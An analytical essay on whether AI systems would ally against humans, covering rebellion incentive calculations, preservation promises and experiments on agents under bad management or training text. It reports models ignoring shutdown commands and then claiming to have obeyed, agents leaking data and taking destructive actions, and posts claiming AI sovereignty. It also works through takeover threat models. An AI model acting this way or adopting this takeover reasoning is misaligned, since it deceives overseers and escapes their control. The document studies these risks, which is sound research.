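A stored AI makes no paperclips, so preservation helps the paperclip AI only if someone might run it again. With a one-in-five risk of being switched off, it expected 800,000 paperclips, and a 10 percent chance of a full restart afterward would raise that to 820,000. An AI that wanted to survive for its own sake might value a promise of preservation much more.

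Such a promise could even encourage rebellion if it covered AIs that had rebelled. The AI that gets 20 for staying loyal and 100 for a successful takeover joins when the chance of success is above 20 percent. If humans would store it after a failed attempt, and it values being stored at 10, it would join at any chance above 11 percent. If humans stored only loyal AIs, loyalty would be worth 30 to it, and it would join only above 30 percent.

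Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether its promise has changed how its models behave. A test would have to compare models that had learned of the promise with similar ones that hadn't, in situations where they might be shut down. Mossakowski and Grass cite experiments that provide a rough way to measure this, in which language models ignored a command to shut down and then claimed to have obeyed it.

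### Overworked agents

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and the economists Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen tested whether working conditions change the political views that models express. They describe the experiment in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (The results were awaiting publication when the Indian news site ThePrint reported on them.) In 3,680 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each played "Worker C" on a team of four, whose job was to summarize a technical document. The researchers varied four conditions independently:

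- **The work.** The manager either accepted the summary quickly or rejected it through five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong.
- **The pay.** Everyone earned the same, or pay depended on performance, on a coin flip, or on a rule that favored a human-operated system.
- **The manager.** The manager was either respectful or curt.
- **The stakes.** The manager either mentioned no consequences or warned that poor performers might be shut down and replaced.

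Afterward, the models rated political statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Those that had done the repetitive work were more likely to question the legitimacy of the system. Their ratings shifted by roughly a tenth to a third of a point, with the largest shift on the statement that society needs radical restructuring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also became more favorable to labor unions and to the idea that AI companies owe their models fair treatment, but the other two models didn't. Neither pay nor the way the manager treated the models made a big difference.

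These results offer little support for the idea that AIs would unite over how humans treat them. Repetitive work mattered more than the threat of shutdown, which is the danger that is supposed to bring AIs together. Hall's team also warn that the models may have been playing a role, since they learned from huge amounts of writing by people who complained about their jobs. They add that some models showed signs of knowing they were in an experiment. Nobody tested whether the models would refuse work, sabotage it or help another AI.

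A smaller follow-up by Hall's team is more relevant to whether a grievance could last. The team asked agents to write notes to future instances of themselves, then gave the notes to new agents with easy work. The notes rarely mentioned politics, but agents that received them from overworked agents still expressed more radical views on average. Companies use similar notes to help agents remember what they have learned, so attitudes could spread to agents that never had the original experience. But each note in this experiment was addressed to a future version of its writer, not to an AI with different goals.

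### What agents do under bad management

Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Workerville*, measured models' actions instead of their opinions. They ran six models through 210 office tasks, each under 16 combinations of good, neutral or bad supervisors, AI coworkers and memories. AI judges, checked against human judges, recorded whether the model leaked information, did something destructive, or did its job badly.

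Under neutral conditions, the models leaked information in 16.5 percent of the relevant sessions. The rate was 60.1 percent with two bad influences and 50.3 percent with all three. Replacing a supportive supervisor with a bad one raised leaks by about 47 percentage points and destructive actions by 46. Replacing good coworkers with bad ones raised leaks by about 21 points and destructive actions by about 48.

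These effects are much larger than the changes in stated attitudes, but they don't show that the agents were retaliating. The bad supervisor also asked them to skip approvals, disclose restricted material and carry out risky operations, so agents that did these things may only have been following orders. An experiment that changed the supervisor's manner but not the requests would separate the two explanations. Some of the bad memories contained resentment, but others recorded times when acting without permission was normal.

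The coworker results are more directly relevant to alliances. Even with a supportive supervisor, adding bad coworkers raised the share of sessions with some unsafe behavior by about 39 percentage points, with increases in all six models. Good treatment by the human supervisor gave little protection against pressure from other agents. Good coworkers reduced the harm from a bad supervisor by only about 6 points overall, and in only three of the six models.

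Luo and colleagues doubt that human-like feelings explain any of this behavior. When they gave an agent with bad memories a supportive supervisor and good coworkers, it behaved worse, which is hard to explain as a response to unfairness. They attribute agents' behavior to how a model processes its instructions, messages and memories, and say that current agents don't experience injustice or think of themselves as employees.

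### What complaints can show

AI agents already talk to each other in the language of shared grievance. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) examined posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that the most common theme, at about 31 percent, was the agents' own sentience and autonomy. Some of these posts declared sovereignty. *How Agents Represent Humans* (2026) reproduces a post from an agent network that calls safety training a lobotomy. One reply offers the support of a union of "autonomous processors" that demands the right to be idle.

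Such posts show that models can produce the language of solidarity, which is unsurprising given how much people have written about labor politics and, in science fiction, robot uprisings. We can't tell from the wording whether an agent's owner asked for it, whether the agent would say the same in another conversation, or whether it would give anything up for other agents. The subtitle of *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) raises a related concern, that "AI discourse causes self-fulfilling (mis)alignment". If so, stories about AIs uniting against their makers could make AIs more likely to do so, even if nobody treated them badly.

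An AI that wanted property for its own purposes would also have a reason to complain that its treatment is unjust, whether or not it felt anything. One test question in *Alignment Pretraining* classifies an AI as misaligned if it uses a legal loophole to acquire property and contracts that make it hard for humans to modify it. Salib and Goldstein want to grant AIs rights close to these openly, so an AI's request for them doesn't by itself show whether it would keep a bargain.

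A lack of complaints is weak evidence that an AI is loyal. An AI planning a takeover would have good reason to sound content, and an AI with no grievance can still take part in an attack, as the Hugging Face agents apparently did.

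## Whether the main division would be AIs against humans

The alliance claim depends on a struggle for control dividing AIs from humans. But AIs work for companies and governments that compete with each other, so each side might include both AIs and people. Most of the arguments come from online discussions and comparisons with human politics. A few experiments are relevant, but they involve language models with no real power to help either side.

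### AIs against AIs

Robin Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of "othering" the AIs, meaning that they fear AIs more than future humans only because AIs seem foreign. Carlsmith (2024) evaluates this accusation in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* Matthew Barnett commented on the essay that Carlsmith had missed another of Hanson's points. People who fear AIs tend to imagine them as a single group, and Hanson doubts that the AIs would act as one.

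Barnett compared AIs to smart people, who could probably defeat everyone else in a fight if they united. They don't unite because they have different interests and hardly think of themselves as a group. He concluded that takeover stories shouldn't treat many AIs, or even many copies of one AI, as a single agent. An AI planning a violent takeover would have to tell others, and any of them might disagree and expose it. An AI trained to catch deception in other AIs would have no strong reason to abandon its training just because the deceiver was also an AI.

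This is a good objection to the idea that AIs would feel loyal to AIs as a group. It is weaker against the claim that AIs would ally, which depends on their interests. The paperclip AI doesn't need to think of itself as an AI to notice that the same switch controls both it and the staple AI. Smart people have no such switch in common, because nobody owns them and the rest of the population can't delete or retrain them.

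In another exchange, Barnett predicted that AIs would have conflicts with each other, as people do, and that humans would be split between the sides. He didn't expect these conflicts to follow today's political lines. A critic gave the example of an AI that escapes from OpenAI and joins North Korea. Barnett answered that this AI would be misaligned with Americans but not with North Koreans, so the word "misaligned" would no longer identify a single side. In his view, wars mostly happen when the institutions that keep the peace break down.

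The critic agreed that escaped AIs would probably look for human allies, so a war might set some AIs and people against other AIs and people. But the AIs that hadn't escaped might also be misaligned, and might not care much which side won. Another commenter, Nick K., thought Barnett was assuming that many AIs would be reliably aligned. Without those AIs, he wrote, AIs might not form a united front, but the result could look the same to humans.

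Suppose the United States relies on the paperclip AI and China on the staple AI, each country has fifty steel mills, and the American side wins a war for all hundred. If Americans can still overrule the paperclip AI, some humans have won, but if they can't, both countries have lost, even though the AIs fought each other to the end. Nick K. is right that a mixed war could be as bad for humans as an alliance of AIs, but the alliance claim would still be false. Each AI would also need human help while the war was close, which would give people an opportunity that an alliance would not.

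### Owners, firms and states

Before writing about why AIs might "aim" to defeat humanity, Karnofsky argued in an essay that AIs with roughly human skills could do so if there were about as many of them as people. He assumed that the AIs would coordinate with each other. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* questions that assumption.

One commenter on Karnofsky's essay thought it unlikely that AI workers would unite, because most of them would belong to corporations, which would use other AIs to watch them. A company can use every tool it has to inspect its own AI, while a rival's AI would usually have no access to it. This weakens arguments for collusion, which often rely on AIs reading each other's code. The commenter didn't find this very reassuring, because power would be spread over AIs, corporations, states and individual people, and nobody knows how to make such a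 system serve humans as a whole.

Karnofsky replied that the argument assumes companies will know how to make their AIs act as intended, and that experts disagree about whether they will. This matters because rivalry between owners divides AIs only if the AIs have a stake in it. Suppose the paperclip AI runs thirty mills for its company, and would run forty if the company took a contract from the staple AI's company. If only a tenth of the steel becomes the paperclips it wants, staying loyal gets it the equivalent of three mills without the contract and four with it. A successful takeover would get it fifty. The prospect of the contract therefore raises the chance of success it needs before rebelling from 6 percent to only 8. If it wanted exactly what its company wants, it would value all forty mills in full, and would need a chance above 80 percent.

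AIs are often compared to lawyers. Prosecutors and defense lawyers have the same training and see each other every day, but they don't usually conspire against their clients. They depend on their employers for money, though, and can lose their licenses for cheating. Companies that could no longer reward or punish their AIs would have little reason to expect the same restraint.

Another argument made online is that a company of misaligned agents can still behave well. If a cat food company stopped making cat food to attempt a military coup, its competitors would take its customers, and the government would probably defeat it. The main reply was that many of these companies' workers might be instances of a few models. If the same model worked for both the cat food company and the police, the two might not be rivals in any useful sense. Defenders of the argument suggested finding the models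 that act together and keeping them out of the economy. But AIs that want the same things would cooperate whether or not the alliance claim was true, so the reply about shared models supports the fear of a takeover more than the alliance claim.

The main division might also run between people who own AIs and people who don't. In the same discussion, a critic argued that highly capable firms could legally use contracts, advertising and lobbying to take nearly everything from ordinary people. The winners might be a trillion AIs and a handful of humans, while most people would lose as much as they would under exclusion.

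### AIs that gather around humans

In the 2022 discussion of Drexler's post, the skeptic who doubted that AIs would ally against humans also described a coalition that might form around keeping humans alive. The skeptic thought people were unlikely to build twenty AIs without making any of them at least partly aligned. Suppose one AI wants to keep humans alive but remove their capacity for pleasure, and another wants to keep them alive and increase it. A natural compromise is to keep humans alive and leave that capacity unchanged. The two AIs together would then be better for humans than either would be alone.

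Other partly aligned AIs would join them, and the remaining AIs would form a rival coalition. The skeptic compared the two groups to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. AIs that care about humans share a goal, while the others would cooperate only out of necessity and later split. Cryptographic methods that let an AI prove something about its goals without revealing everything else would help the partly aligned AIs find each other. The skeptic expected humans to survive but not to stay in charge, and how much power they had would depend on which AIs won.

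Other commenters doubted this. One still imagined the AIs killing everyone and dividing the universe, the only difference being that people might have liked the result slightly more. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union, which was not a democracy, did much of the fighting against Germany, and that democracies today willingly trade with autocracies. A third thought that AIs would avoid a wasteful war by combining their goals.

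The proposal depends on the other AIs not staying united. Suppose six of twenty equally strong AIs are partly aligned, and humans have as much power as two AIs. A coalition of humans and those six would have the strength of eight AIs and would lose to the other fourteen. If the fourteen split into two hostile groups of seven, the coalition would be stronger than either group. A treaty that the fourteen couldn't break would prevent that split.

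The compromise also works only if the AIs are misaligned in different ways. If both AIs in the skeptic's example wanted to remove pleasure, they would have nothing to compromise about. Developers who train all their AIs by similar methods may well give them the same flaws.

### Why AIs might still form a bloc

In the comments on *Why Not Wait on AI Risk*, a discussion of an essay by Hanson, Kokotajlo gave several reasons to expect AIs to form a coalition, including a historical one. European powers fought each other constantly but still managed to divide other people's land, and Kokotajlo mentions the Opium Wars and the Boxer Rebellion in China. Russia and Japan, for example, were both part of the force that occupied Beijing in 1900, and they went to war with each other less than four years later. But the occupying powers didn't divide all of China into colonies, partly because none of them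 wanted its rivals to get the best parts. So this history includes both the kind of alliance Kokotajlo expects and the mistrust that can limit it.

Kokotajlo also considered a case in which all the AIs but one joined with humans to defeat the odd one out. He argued that the winners would then have to choose their next victim. As AIs got stronger, humans would eventually become more of a burden than a help to their partners, and an AI that didn't have to protect people would have an advantage in a war against other AIs. He expected each group of AIs to begin with many human followers, probably attracted by false promises, and to discard them once the AIs had settled their conflict. His view matches Barnett's on how the conflict would start but not on how it would end.

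A skeptic, apparently Hanson, accepted that AIs could become powerful but doubted that they would naturally form a coalition. Kokotajlo had compared AIs allying against humans to humans ganging up on horses. The skeptic replied that horses are terrible at coordinating compared to humans, that horses didn't build humans, and that no human began life serving a particular horse in a society of horses.

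Kokotajlo agreed that bad coordination was a big part of why horses lost, but thought humans were as bad at it compared to AIs as horses were compared to humans. He answered the point about service with a story about Atlantis, an imaginary island with the technology of ancient Greece and cliffs that no army can climb. Europeans arrive in 1500 and can land only with permission. The Atlanteans buy European slaves and hire European craftsmen, but their religion forbids them to learn European languages or science. By 1800 Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run almost the whole economy. The Europeans began as servants and the change was gradual, but Kokotajlo thought it very implausible that the Atlanteans would still be in control.

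The story is a good argument against relying on the fact that AIs start out as our servants, but a weaker argument that AIs would ally against us. The Atlanteans could lose everything even if the Spanish, French and English on the island fought each other, with Atlanteans on every side. The argument also depends heavily on the ban on learning, which stands in for the assumption that humans could never keep up with AIs.

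The AIs would have more in common than the Europeans did. If they came from the same base model, they might want similar things, or at least find each other easy to predict. The law treats them all as property, whatever their goals. Within one company, the same staff and monitoring tools would oversee all of them. A trick that fooled the monitors, like those the Hugging Face agents were looking for, would therefore be useful to every AI there.

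Kokotajlo also called an alliance against humans a natural Schelling point, or focal point, which matters most if AIs have to choose sides without talking. Suppose the paperclip AI and the staple AI could each divide the world by company, by country, by developer, by goal, or into AIs and humans. If they chose at random, they would pick the same division one time in five. If the division into AIs and humans stood out to both, they would nearly always choose it. But an AI that worked for a company all day might find the division by company just as obvious.

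Whether the main division would be AIs against humans depends on how well AIs can coordinate by the time they have real power. One view is that this ability will improve gradually and humans will hand over control when AIs are only slightly better at coordinating than they are. On this view, humans would never face a perfectly united bloc of AIs while still in charge. That helps humans only if they can keep some protection after handing over control.

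### When one division overrides the others

Political sociologists have studied a similar question about human societies. They call two divisions cross-cutting if people on the same side of one are often on opposite sides of the other. In Switzerland, both German speakers and French speakers include Catholics and Protestants, so someone's opponent on one issue may be an ally on another. In Northern Ireland, religion, national loyalty and political power have mostly divided people along the same line. Ralf Dahrendorf argued in *Class and Class Conflict in Industrial Society* (1959) that conflict becomes more intense when divisions coincide, as when the people who give orders also have the money and status.

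The paperclip AI's choice of side might work the same way. Suppose ending humans' power to delete AIs is worth twenty mills to it, while helping its company defeat the staple AI's company is worth thirty because it would keep some of the winnings. If it can't do both, it stays with its company. If its company stops sharing the winnings, it sides with the staple AI for the twenty mills.

In 1970, the political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor proposed a measure of how much two divisions cross-cut each other. It is the share of all pairs of individuals who are on the same side of one division but on opposite sides of the other. Suppose there are fifty humans and fifty AIs, and that every human owns property and no AI does. The two divisions coincide, so the measure is zero. If half of the humans own nothing, it rises to 38 percent, because those humans are on the same side of the property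 division as the AIs. If half of the AIs also own property, it is about 50 percent.

The measure counts all divisions equally, although some matter much more than others. An AI that can own property but expects deletion next month may still care mostly about the deletion. The table shows a rough judgment of how the differences between AIs and humans might line up at three stages.

| Difference | Now | If AIs gain rights while humans keep some power | If AIs hold nearly all the power |
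|---|---|---|---|
| Law | All AIs are property | Some AIs can own things and sue | Courts can no longer restrain AIs |
| Wealth | AIs own nothing, and many people own little | Rich and poor on both sides | AIs can take whatever humans still own |
| Power | Some people control the machines | Companies and states rely on different AIs | AIs control the machines |
| Division most likely to matter | Companies and states | Mixed coalitions | AIs against humans, unless one AI is far ahead |

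Law and wealth already separate AIs from humans. Power does not yet, because AIs can do little about their position and most people don't control AIs either. The most dangerous sequence would be for AIs to gain power long before they had anything to lose under human law, because every AI would then have the same reason to want that law to end. Rights of the kind that Salib and Goldstein propose could blur the division between AIs and humans, but only while humans could still enforce those rights.

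### Whether language models favor other AIs

In an experiment published in 2025, Walter Laurito, Jan Kulveit and other researchers tested whether language models discriminate against humans. They asked models to choose between two consumer products, two academic papers or two films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models consistently tended to choose the option that a language model had described.

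This could harm people without any alliance, for example if companies used AIs to screen job applications. But it isn't evidence of solidarity, because a model may just prefer text that resembles its own. Preferring the staple AI's prose would not make the paperclip AI give up any steel. An experiment closer to the alliance claim would test whether a model gives up something to help an AI whose goals conflict with its own.

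### Whether talk of two camps could create them

Language models learn from text that includes stories about AIs turning on people. *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether such text changes how models behave. The study trained several fairly small models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and varied only what the training text said about AI.

They then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned action and a misaligned one that would help an AI pursue many different goals. One scenario, based on *AI 2027*, asked the model to design its successor. The model could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The researchers also wrote millions of documents about AIs in situations like 2,671 of these scenarios. They wrote none for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect of the documents would carry over to those scenarios.

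| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents made up only about 1 percent of the training text. Documents about misaligned AIs had a small effect, and only on the scenarios they resembled. Documents about aligned AIs had a much larger effect, which carried over to the other scenarios.

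Developers normally train a model further to make it helpful and safe. After such training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given extra documents about aligned AIs still made misaligned choices only 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The model given documents about misaligned AIs throughout its training did slightly better than the ordinary one. However, adding documents about misaligned AIs only near the end of the first stage of training could make models lastingly worse.

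These results support the general idea that models learn what an AI is supposed to do from descriptions of AIs. They don't show that stories about AIs uniting against humans make AIs more likely to unite. The scenarios were about what a single AI would do, and the researchers didn't test descriptions of humans and AIs as two camps. The models were also small and chose between two written answers, which may be weak evidence of what capable agents would do with real power. If the results do carry over, describing AIs that consider joining a plot and refuse would probably help more than not mentioning plots, since the most effective documents often described an AI that considered the misaligned action and rejected it.

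Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude describes how the company wants its models to think and behave. In it, Anthropic writes that Claude need not see humans and AIs as opposing camps or feel like an outsider to human civilization. Anthropic also asks Claude not to help other AIs, including copies of itself, escape human oversight. The pretraining results make it plausible that such text has some influence. But a model could learn to say that there are no camps and still find, in a particular situation, that it had more to gain from another AI than from people.

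Carlsmith's essay is about the opposite mistake, in which people create the camps. He accepts that some differences justify fear. If someone who enjoys murder is about to gain power, trying to stop him is reasonable and compatible with tolerance. He also finds Hanson's reassurances weak. Training AIs to fit into the human economy might not give them human values, and laws that protect people might not restrain AIs that have most of the physical power.

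Carlsmith warns that people have often mistaken those who were merely different for those who wanted to kill them, and he worries that humanity will treat digital minds horribly. He thinks anyone who wants to control what AIs value should feel some discomfort about it. Hanson argues that future humans will also have values we dislike. This makes the discomfort worse, because the reasoning for controlling what AIs value would also justify controlling our descendants.

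Shutting down all AIs in response to one AI's crime could make them unite, though Carlsmith doesn't claim that treating AIs as enemies would do so. An honest AI would lose as much as the guilty one, and would have less reason to warn people about the next plot. Shutting down only the guilty AIs would avoid this, but people would need to know which ones were honest, which will get harder as AIs become more capable.
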